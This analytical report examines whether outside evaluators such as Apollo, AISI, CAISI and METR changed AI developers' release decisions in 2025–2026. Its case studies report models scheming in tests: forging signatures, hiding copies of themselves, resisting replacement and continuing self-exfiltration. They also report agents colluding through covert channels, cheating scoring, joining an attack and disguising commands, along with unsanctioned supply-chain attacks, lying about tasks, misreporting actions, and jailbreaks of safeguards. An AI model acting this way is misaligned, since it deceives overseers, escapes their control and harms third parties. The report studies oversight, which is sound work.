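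Some invented figures show how strong the temptation to skip an outside test could be. Suppose the test is worth $5 million to a developer because it finds weaknesses that are cheap to fix. One test in five also finds something serious, and the law then forces a delay costing $60 million. The test has an expected cost of $12 million, so the developer is $7 million better off without it. A penalty of more than $7 million for skipping the test would change that, as would a law requiring the test in every case.

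SB 53 avoids part of this problem. It requires developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the state, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Companies can therefore test for deception without having to report each instance they find. However, this also means that an evaluator's most worrying result may not trigger a report.

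There is little direct evidence from AI so far. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI still gave GPT-5.5 to AISI, CAISI and Apollo that spring. This counts against the idea that any legal duty will lead developers to shut evaluators out, but it is a mild test because evaluators' findings don't trigger a delay under the law. The EU's powers would be a harder test. If developers gave outside evaluators less access after August 2026, or signed narrower agreements with them, that idea would look much stronger.

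## AI evaluators' findings and the fixes that followed

In spring 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of its Claude Opus 4 model, and Apollo advised against deploying that version. Anthropic released a later version that May. This is probably the clearest early test of whether an evaluator's recommendation matters, because most AI evaluators publish findings without recommending for or against release, and because both Anthropic and Apollo have published accounts of the case.

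### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

According to the model's system card, Anthropic wanted an outside check for blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo placed the early version in simulated workplaces where it could pursue a goal by deceiving the people in charge. For example, a scenario might include information that a new system was about to replace the model, along with a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Apollo sometimes told the model that nothing mattered except its goal, and sometimes only stated the goal.

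The early version deceived people more than any other frontier model Apollo Research had studied. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes the most extreme transcript, in which the model forged a legal commitment with fake signatures, hid copies of itself and wrote programs to restore its preferred settings later. Apollo thought such attempts would probably have failed, and it didn't consider the model capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming. But it advised against "deploying this model either internally or externally" because the model deceived so often when deception was useful.

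Anthropic said in the system card that the findings largely matched what its staff had already seen. It attributed them mostly to the model following harmful instructions too readily when they appeared in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic had not yet addressed this fault in the version Apollo tested. It also pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were artificial and that many included instructions to pursue a goal at any cost. Even so, it called the increase in deception over its previous model highly concerning.

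Anthropic then trained the model further. In a risk report later that year, Anthropic (2025) explained that alignment evaluations had influenced the training mainly at a high level, such as how much of it dealt with harmful requests and with system prompts. This explanation covers evaluations in general, not Apollo's specifically. Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests, so Anthropic could hardly have trained the model to pass them, but Anthropic also had less information for finding the cause.

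Anthropic released the model without results from Apollo on the final version. Based on its own similar tests, it believed the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* praised the system card overall but found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again. There may have been little time to do so. One of Apollo's transcripts carries the date April 29, 2025, and Apollo gave its scenarios believable dates, so it was probably testing about three weeks before the release.

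Apollo tested the released model afterward, with Anthropic's permission to publish the comparison. It used seven tasks.

| Instructions to the model | Tasks with less scheming than before | Tasks with more | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters except the goal | 4 | 3 | Not significant |
| A goal without the extra push, or no goal | 5 | 1 | Fell by about half |

These results only partly support Anthropic's account. If the early version schemed mainly because it obeyed its system prompt too readily, fixing that fault should have reduced scheming most in tests with the most forceful prompts, but scheming in those tests barely changed. In tests without forceful prompts, the released model still schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, so Anthropic's belief that the final version was in line with other models was too optimistic, at least compared with its own earlier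 models.

Apollo now calls its advice "soft" and remains unsure whether it was too cautious, because it didn't know what safeguards Anthropic would put around the model. It would now recommend that Anthropic investigate the cause of the scheming and do more safety training before deployment. Whether Anthropic followed the original advice depends on how it is read. Anthropic followed it literally, since it never released the early version, though it was unlikely to release an unfinished model anyway. It also did more safety training, as Apollo would now recommend. But if the advice meant that Apollo should be satisfied before any version of Opus 4 came out, Anthropic ignored it.

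The change to the model is weak evidence of Apollo's influence, because Anthropic already knew about the main fault and had strong reasons to fix it. Apollo may have made the problem seem more urgent, but neither account establishes that. Apollo's effect on disclosure is clearer, since Anthropic's own system card included Apollo's advice against deployment.

Anthropic also released Opus 4 with a weakness that its own staff had found. If the model believed it had begun escaping from the company's servers, it would usually continue. Anthropic started to address this so late in training that the model still largely behaved this way at launch. The company argued that its security was good enough to stop such an escape and that the model rarely started one. It would probably have given the same answer to an outside evaluator who had found the weakness.

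### Repairs to safeguards in 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what AISI and CAISI had found in their safeguards. OpenAI's account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), describes the clearest fix. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that it first thought were useless to an attacker, then worked out how to combine them with an attack on the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites.

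OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them. CAISI's report almost certainly prompted the fix, because the fix was quick and matched the report, and OpenAI described the flaws as novel. OpenAI might eventually have found them itself, but even CAISI's specialists nearly dismissed them. Customers already had the product, so the fix did not affect the launch.

AISI's work with OpenAI was larger. It began in May 2025 with the safeguards against biological misuse and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly weekly, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, about one per meeting. In response, OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its usage rules, and how it trained its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous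 requests and answers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reported that testers, including AISI, found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI deployed fixes before the launch.

AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. It could still get past the full system, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI released GPT-5 with this known weakness, arguing that it would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. That argument is plausible, but it depends on how well the bans work, and OpenAI had switched them off for AISI's tests.

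OpenAI reports no change to either launch date. It did not tie the testing to a particular launch, so AISI could start about two months before the first one, which left time for repairs. That early start may be why OpenAI didn't need a delay, so counting only delays would miss this kind of influence. A drawback of continuous testing is that AISI never has to say whether a model is ready.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers attacked several versions, before and after release. They got past early versions with hidden instructions and disguised requests, and Anthropic patched or improved the filters in response. Anthropic says one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than the single attack.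 This is the largest change that either company credited to the testers. Anthropic was still working to address another universal jailbreak when it published the account.

Anthropic doesn't say how many weaknesses there were in total, how long repairs took or when the redesign happened. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic had already planned a redesign or whether the new version was ready when Opus 4 came out.

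Both accounts come from the companies and describe successes, and neither lists a finding that the company decided not to fix. AISI welcomed both in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which describes the purpose of the work as helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. By that standard, the work succeeded even though it changed no launch dates.

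### What the British government counts

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) credits AISI with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models, securing access agreements with the major developers and growing to over 100 technical staff. These figures measure AISI's activity but don't show whether developers fixed the weaknesses it found.

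The department lists AISI's work under the goal of "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that goal is the share of British adults who say they recently experienced potentially harmful content or behavior online. AISI could prompt dozens of repairs to AI safeguards without changing that share.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. If it attacked the safeguards of 30 systems and got past them all, the share of similar systems that could withstand it is probably below 10%. If it attacked the safeguards of only ten and tested the other 20 only for dangerous abilities, the share could be as high as 26%. Either way, a developer can fix many vulnerabilities and still have safeguards that fail.

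The fixes still do some good. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to attack two models, which suggests that fixes can make attacks much harder. But attackers and testers improve too. In February 2026, AISI announced that it had an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

GPT-5.6 followed the same pattern a few months later. The security company Penligent reports that, according to the model's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, OpenAI fixed those specific attacks, and AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI had also run its large automated search for jailbreaks on this model. If that search came first, it missed attacks that AISI then found, which would be good evidence that outside testing added something. OpenAI concluded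 in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risks, and released the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. AISI published its own evaluation afterward. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

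The published evaluation can't have caused the restriction, because the restriction came first. AISI may have shared results with Anthropic privately, but the company had its own evidence of what the model could do. At most, AISI gave the public a reason to believe Anthropic's concern was genuine. This has some value because a company can attract attention by calling its product too dangerous to release.

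GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, makes a useful comparison.

| AISI's test | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack on a corporate network | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Expert-level hacking tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Simulated attack on an industrial control system | Not completed | Not completed |
| Availability on April 30, 2026 | Selected organizations | General |

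Three successes in ten and two in ten are much too close to rank the models. GPT-5.5's launch documents reported one success in ten, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) may have run more attempts or counted differently. AISI found that both models substantially exceeded its earlier trends. In February it had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months.

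The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out the difference in availability between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the day AISI published its results for GPT-5.5. AISI had found about the same hacking ability in both models, but the two companies made opposite release decisions. Mythos Preview may have been more dangerous in ways that AISI's tests missed, and OpenAI was also relying on its safeguards to prevent misuse. But the comparison suggests that the developer's own judgment mattered more than the evaluator's finding.

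AISI had broken those safeguards in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* confirms that AISI could not verify the repaired version, so OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after a serious outside finding without an outside test showing that the repair worked. A retest by AISI might have delayed the release by only days, since the original attack took hours.

### Results published after launch

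Several of AISI's evaluations appeared after the model had come out, even when the testing took place beforehand.

| Model | Developer released it | AISI published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 22, 2024 | November 19, 2024 | 28 days |
| OpenAI o1 | December 5, 2024 | December 18, 2024 | 13 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | November 26, 2025 | 2 days |
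| GPT-5.5 | By April 24, 2026 | April 30, 2026 | At least 6 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | System card on September 3, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | 25 days from the card |

The date for GPT-5.5 is the day OpenAI updated a system card that was already public, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

The developers could have received the results privately before launch, as OpenAI clearly did with GPT-5.5, so the results could still have affected the release. But customers, journalists and lawmakers could not use AISI's account to object beforehand. They had only what the developer chose to put in its system card.

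Astra is the most worrying case. In AISI's simulations, it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI called this a new evaluation, so it may have run the tests after the launch. If so, OpenAI could still retrain the model or restrict access to it, but could no longer delay the release.

AISI has also begun to offer more general advice. In October 2026 it published its view of which technical practices developers most urgently need. This is closer to a recommendation than a test result is, but it applies to the whole industry rather than to a particular release.

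### METR's reviews

METR increasingly checks developers' claims about risk rather than attacking their safeguards. Its critical 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came too late to affect the launches of models already in use. The reviews could still lead Anthropic to make a better argument next time, but that would change its reporting rather than its release decisions.

METR's requests had a more visible effect during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices. The investigators raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had assembled the records, and OpenAI invited them back to clarify. They noted in their second report that the records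 were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again to review a fuller set. They spent six days there in all, instead of the two OpenAI had planned.

OpenAI acted on two specific concerns within about two weeks, and the dates and content match so closely that METR's reports almost certainly caused both invitations. The added data improved the investigation but did not change how OpenAI releases or contains its models.

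METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat the scoring system. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, METR found that an agent had disguised a command it ran, though only in small trials.

The report also describes a repair that did not go far enough. On June 26 an agent gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages, where other agents were already leaving messages. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, addressed the access flaw and switched to a fresh copy of the store. It restarted the experiments on July 7. By the next day agents were communicating through the new copy, because they could still create folders there and use the folder names as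 messages. A retest might have revealed this remaining way to communicate.

OpenAI accepted only part of what METR wanted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for independent investigations to establish what the agents did and why. The second part would examine whether training had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would work. OpenAI allowed the investigators to pursue much of the first part, but its planned countermeasures were outside the scope, so METR could not tell the public whether those countermeasures were adequate.

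OpenAI later tightened its controls on internal use, but it is hard to credit METR because OpenAI says its own security team discovered the agents' activity, and it was already investigating when METR arrived. OpenAI's report on the incident drew partly on METR's work, so METR may have improved the company's understanding of what happened. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to sell, so there was no immediate release for METR to influence.

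METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run its analysis. It admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Anthropic has also said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems.

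### Comparing the cases

The table lists 11 cases from 2025 and 2026. "None" in the advice column means the evaluator made no public recommendation about the release or the model.

| Evaluator, model and date | Finding | Public advice | Developer's response | Release | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Claude Opus 4, spring 2025 | Early version schemed more than any model Apollo had studied | Don't deploy it | More training | Later version released before Apollo retested | Accounts from both sides |
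| AISI and CAISI, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Several ways past the filters | None | Patches and a redesign | No date change reported | Anthropic's account |
| AISI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, May to August 2025 | More than a dozen weaknesses | None | Repairs, with repeated retests | No date change reported | OpenAI's account, with AISI's view |
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Two flaws that worked together | None | Fixed in one business day | Already released | OpenAI's account |
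| AISI, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | First to complete the network attack | None | None known | Already restricted | Press account of AISI's results |
| AISI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Universal jailbreak | None | Several updates, not verified | Released | OpenAI's card and accounts of AISI's results |
| Apollo, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Lied about an impossible task in 29% of samples | None | None known | Released | OpenAI's summary |
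| AISI, GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None | Fixed the reported attacks | Released | Secondhand account of OpenAI's card |
| METR, Anthropic's risk reports, 2026 | Some conclusions poorly supported | None | None known | Already released | Documents from both sides |
| METR, OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | About 1,200 agents communicated, and 700 joined an attack | None | Supplied fuller records | None at issue | METR's report |
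| AISI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier models | None | None known | System card already out | AISI's summary |

Developers repaired a safeguard in five of the 11 cases and changed a model in one. The other five cases show no known change to a model or its safeguards. None of the 11 cases shows a changed release date.

The evidence that the evaluator caused the change varies across the six cases. It is strongest for the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. It is also good for AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 and for Anthropic's redesign, because the companies link specific repairs to the evaluators' findings, though neither company has published dated plans from before the tests. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, the evaluator probably contributed, but OpenAI was also running large searches of its own. The evidence is weakest for the changes to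 Opus 4, because Anthropic already knew about the model's main fault.

Five repairs in 11 cases cannot be read as an adoption rate, because companies and evaluators chose which cases to publish and one row can cover many weaknesses. AISI reported more weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 alone than there are cases in the table, so counting by weakness would probably make developers look far more responsive.

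The absence of delays is also less conclusive than it looks. The evaluator clearly had findings before a launch in only six cases, and only Apollo publicly advised against deployment. Even if those six were a random sample, zero delays would be consistent with a true delay rate as high as 39%. A developer could also have postponed a launch by a few days without telling anyone.

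## AI releases delayed, limited or cancelled, and evaluators bypassed

In 2026, AI companies made changes to their releases that were bigger than the repairs that followed evaluators' findings. In June, the US government caused Anthropic to take two new models offline and OpenAI to limit a launch to about 20 customers. OpenAI slowed one launch in August and cancelled another in September after its own tests. An advisory evaluator could still have influenced any of these decisions by supplying the evidence for it.

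### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taken offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

At 1:15 p.m. that Friday, administration officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article. The officials cited a national security concern without defining it. Anthropic asked for more information, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a binding order.

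The order was an export control. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a special license to distribute the models abroad or share them with anyone who wasn't a US citizen, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

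*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier did not require licenses for new models, but the Commerce Department could still impose that requirement under export law.

### The evidence behind the order

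The warning came from Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. That Friday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

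Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. The Commerce Department's own review and testing of Fable 5 had not revealed significant concerns either, and NSA officials had no part in Friday's decision. The evaluators' reassuring results did not prevent the suspension once the White House was alarmed.

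Anthropic argued that Amazon had found nothing unusual. When Anthropic tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others agreed. According to the Times, several officials thought Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the research and said, "It's not a jailbreak." Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed a letter complaining that the order had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems.

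The government didn't publish its evidence. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS that officials feared users could get around safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns.

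A better argument for the government's side is that a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could be a sign of a larger one, even if the first output it lets through is harmless. Those safeguards are all that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. That risk would have been a good reason to retest Fable 5 urgently, but it is a weaker reason for shutting it down within hours, when thousands of hours of testing had found no way to reach the dangerous abilities.

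Politics may also have contributed to the order. Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months over military use of the company's models, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market although it could do what Amazon had reported, which suggests that Amazon's finding alone doesn't explain the order. Outsiders can't tell how much the feud contributed.

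### How the models came back

Sacks soon wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return to general release (InfoQ, 2026). With the government's involvement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

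The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after Anthropic had suspended it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic made security commitments in exchange. Anthropic's own list includes:

- earlier access for government testers to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
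- Anthropic staff to work with the testers, and computing power for their research
- prompt notice to the government of significant jailbreaks and misuse

The order certainly caused the suspension, because Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but was complying. The government's pressure probably led to the new classifier too, since Anthropic reviewed the reported behavior and still considered it routine defensive work. But Anthropic might have blocked the technique anyway, because its classifiers already blocked many harmless requests as a safety margin.

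CAISI's role is harder to judge. If it already thought highly of the old safeguards, its test of the new ones can't show that Anthropic had removed a serious danger. The test may still have given the government a respectable way to end the dispute, in which case CAISI's advice led to an earlier release.

CAISI also gained from the government's recent forced shutdown of Anthropic's best model, because Anthropic promised government testers more time, staff and computing power. Those promises are voluntary, but the shutdown gives Anthropic a good reason to keep them.

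Anthropic's response to the episode was not to reject government control altogether. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
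- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first item. An agreed scale might have helped officials see that before they acted, and it would make an evaluator's finding easier for a regulator or release committee to interpret.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

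While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few partners that the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

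OpenAI agreed and announced the limited release on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that about 20 customers got access at first. OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback on them. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later, and by September 1 the main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was OpenAI's current frontier model (Fortune, 2026).

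OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but told the government that it was, in Altman's words, "not our preferred long term model". The company presented the limited release as the quickest way to a broad release.

The government had seen GPT-5.6's abilities before the launch. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. In its own tests, OpenAI had found the model to be below the company's Critical level for hacking. The model found the beginnings of an exploit in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but produced no working attack. But OpenAI admitted that the model could pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools.

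AISI had also broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of its testing before the launch. OpenAI and the government's side attributed the limited release to the model's abilities and the lack of a finished testing framework, although the jailbreaks would have been a natural reason too. AISI's results may have reached American officials privately, but even then they would have been one influence among several.

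The dates suggest that the order against Anthropic made this request hard to refuse. Fable 5 was still unavailable when Altman spoke to Lutnick about the launch on June 24, and Lutnick had signed the letter that removed it. To use invented figures, if a two-week limited release would cost OpenAI $50 million in lost sales and an order like the one against Anthropic would cost it $500 million, refusing would make sense only if OpenAI thought the chance of such an order was below 10%. Before June 12, the chance would have looked close to zero because the government had never done anything like it. Two weeks later, few executives would have put it below 10%.

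However, OpenAI might have agreed to the government's request even without the example of Fable 5. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order, and denied that the government was becoming more heavy-handed. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human attacks on the safeguards before the full launch. If OpenAI would have done that testing anyway, the request changed its plans less. Still, the example of Fable 5 must have made refusing look much riskier.

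Critics objected mainly to the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said the government was turning its existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, complained that the informal system had no consistent rules or firm limits. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, a company the government treats unfairly has little recourse.

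Others worried about competition. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that Sacks had blamed Anthropic for the trouble over Fable 5, but after the request to OpenAI he warned against abandoning the administration's pro-innovation strategy. Axios also cited two security evaluations in which Chinese models had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If that is right, holding back an American model for two weeks keeps fewer abilities from attackers than officials may have hoped, though it can still give defenders a head start with that model.

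### The slowing of GPT-6 Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1

OpenAI next slowed a model without being asked. In August, it paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra over the model's hacking ability and voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations. It had not announced an earlier launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how many days the extra work added.

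On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had expected to release it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The model did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it kept to what the user had authorized and whether it reported its own actions accurately.

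Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Jain described the trade-off as keeping a model within its instructions without making it lazy when a task gets difficult (Kobie, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, 2026).

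The Associated Press called this a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. Both can be right, since a company can cancel one version and release a corrected one later. On the outcome scale used for the other cases, this is a cancellation of GPT-6.1 itself.

The decision is good evidence that internal testing can stop a release. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, and the company's head of safety systems explained the decision. The press accounts mention no outside evaluator.

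However, outsiders had found similar problems in the previous version. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding describes independent tests in which GPT-6 Astra overstepped its assigned limits. On September 28, the same day as the cancellation, AISI published its finding about Astra's unsanctioned attacks. METR had also investigated the Hugging Face break-in over the summer. This work may have made OpenAI pay more attention to whether its models stayed within their instructions, but the evidence of influence is weak because OpenAI's own incidents had given it the same reason to worry.

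OpenAI's different treatment of Astra and GPT-6.1 suggests that it relied mainly on its own test results. OpenAI reported in its safety overview of Astra that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI found Astra worse than earlier models in one kind of simulation, but no known change to the model followed. When OpenAI's own tests showed that GPT-6.1 had got worse, it cancelled the launch. The comparison is imperfect because AISI published its findings after Astra's release, and the two sets of tests may have measured different behavior.

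Cancelling GPT-6.1 also cost OpenAI less than cancelling an entirely new product would have, because the company had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a worse product for paying customers, so OpenAI's commercial interests partly favored waiting.

OpenAI was under a lot of public pressure when it held the model back. It had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, and the week before it had paused training of its most advanced models. AI executives were due to meet Trump the day after the announcement. The internal tests explain why OpenAI held back this model in particular, but under less pressure it might have responded to the same results with only a warning in the system card.

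### AISI left out of testing

At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI for testing, the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to a set of US organizations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access to international partners. It didn't say publicly that the government had told it to leave AISI out.

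On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

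A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and it expected to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy set the order of testing but did not always exclude AISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June and tested GPT-6 Astra during the week it came out.

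The administration dropped the request, ending AISI's exclusion, according to an October 11 Telegraph report that Reuters summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Some accounts say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic, because at least five weeks had passed since it released Mythos 5.1. The reversal allowed companies to share new models with AISI again but didn't require them to.

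No release is known to have waited for AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported after both companies had launched their new models that AISI would not get access to them. It is not publicly known whether those launches had waited for American testers.

The British government also did not appear to penalise Anthropic for leaving AISI out. After the release of Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with industry partners, including Anthropic. The government may have complained in private, but a developer deciding whether to wait for AISI would have seen no public penalty for going ahead.

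### Comparing the sources of pressure

| Model and date | Who applied the pressure | Power used | Known evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department and White House | Binding export control | Amazon's report; the department's earlier tests found no significant concerns | Offline for everyone for two weeks or more |
| GPT-5.6, June | Two White House offices | Request, soon after the order against Anthropic | Preview of the model's abilities; OpenAI's tests | About 20 approved customers first |
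| GPT-6 Astra, August | OpenAI | Its own decision | OpenAI's view that the model might reach Critical | Slower, staged release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Its own decision | Two internal evaluations | Not released |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Probably the White House | Probably a request | None from AISI before release | Released to US organizations without AISI's testing |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September | White House | Request | No AISI test reported before release | Launched without waiting for AISI |

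None of these delays, limits or cancellations can be traced to an advisory evaluator alone. The government had binding power in the first case and could plausibly threaten to use it in the second. OpenAI made the two Astra decisions itself, just as Anthropic had itself decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April.

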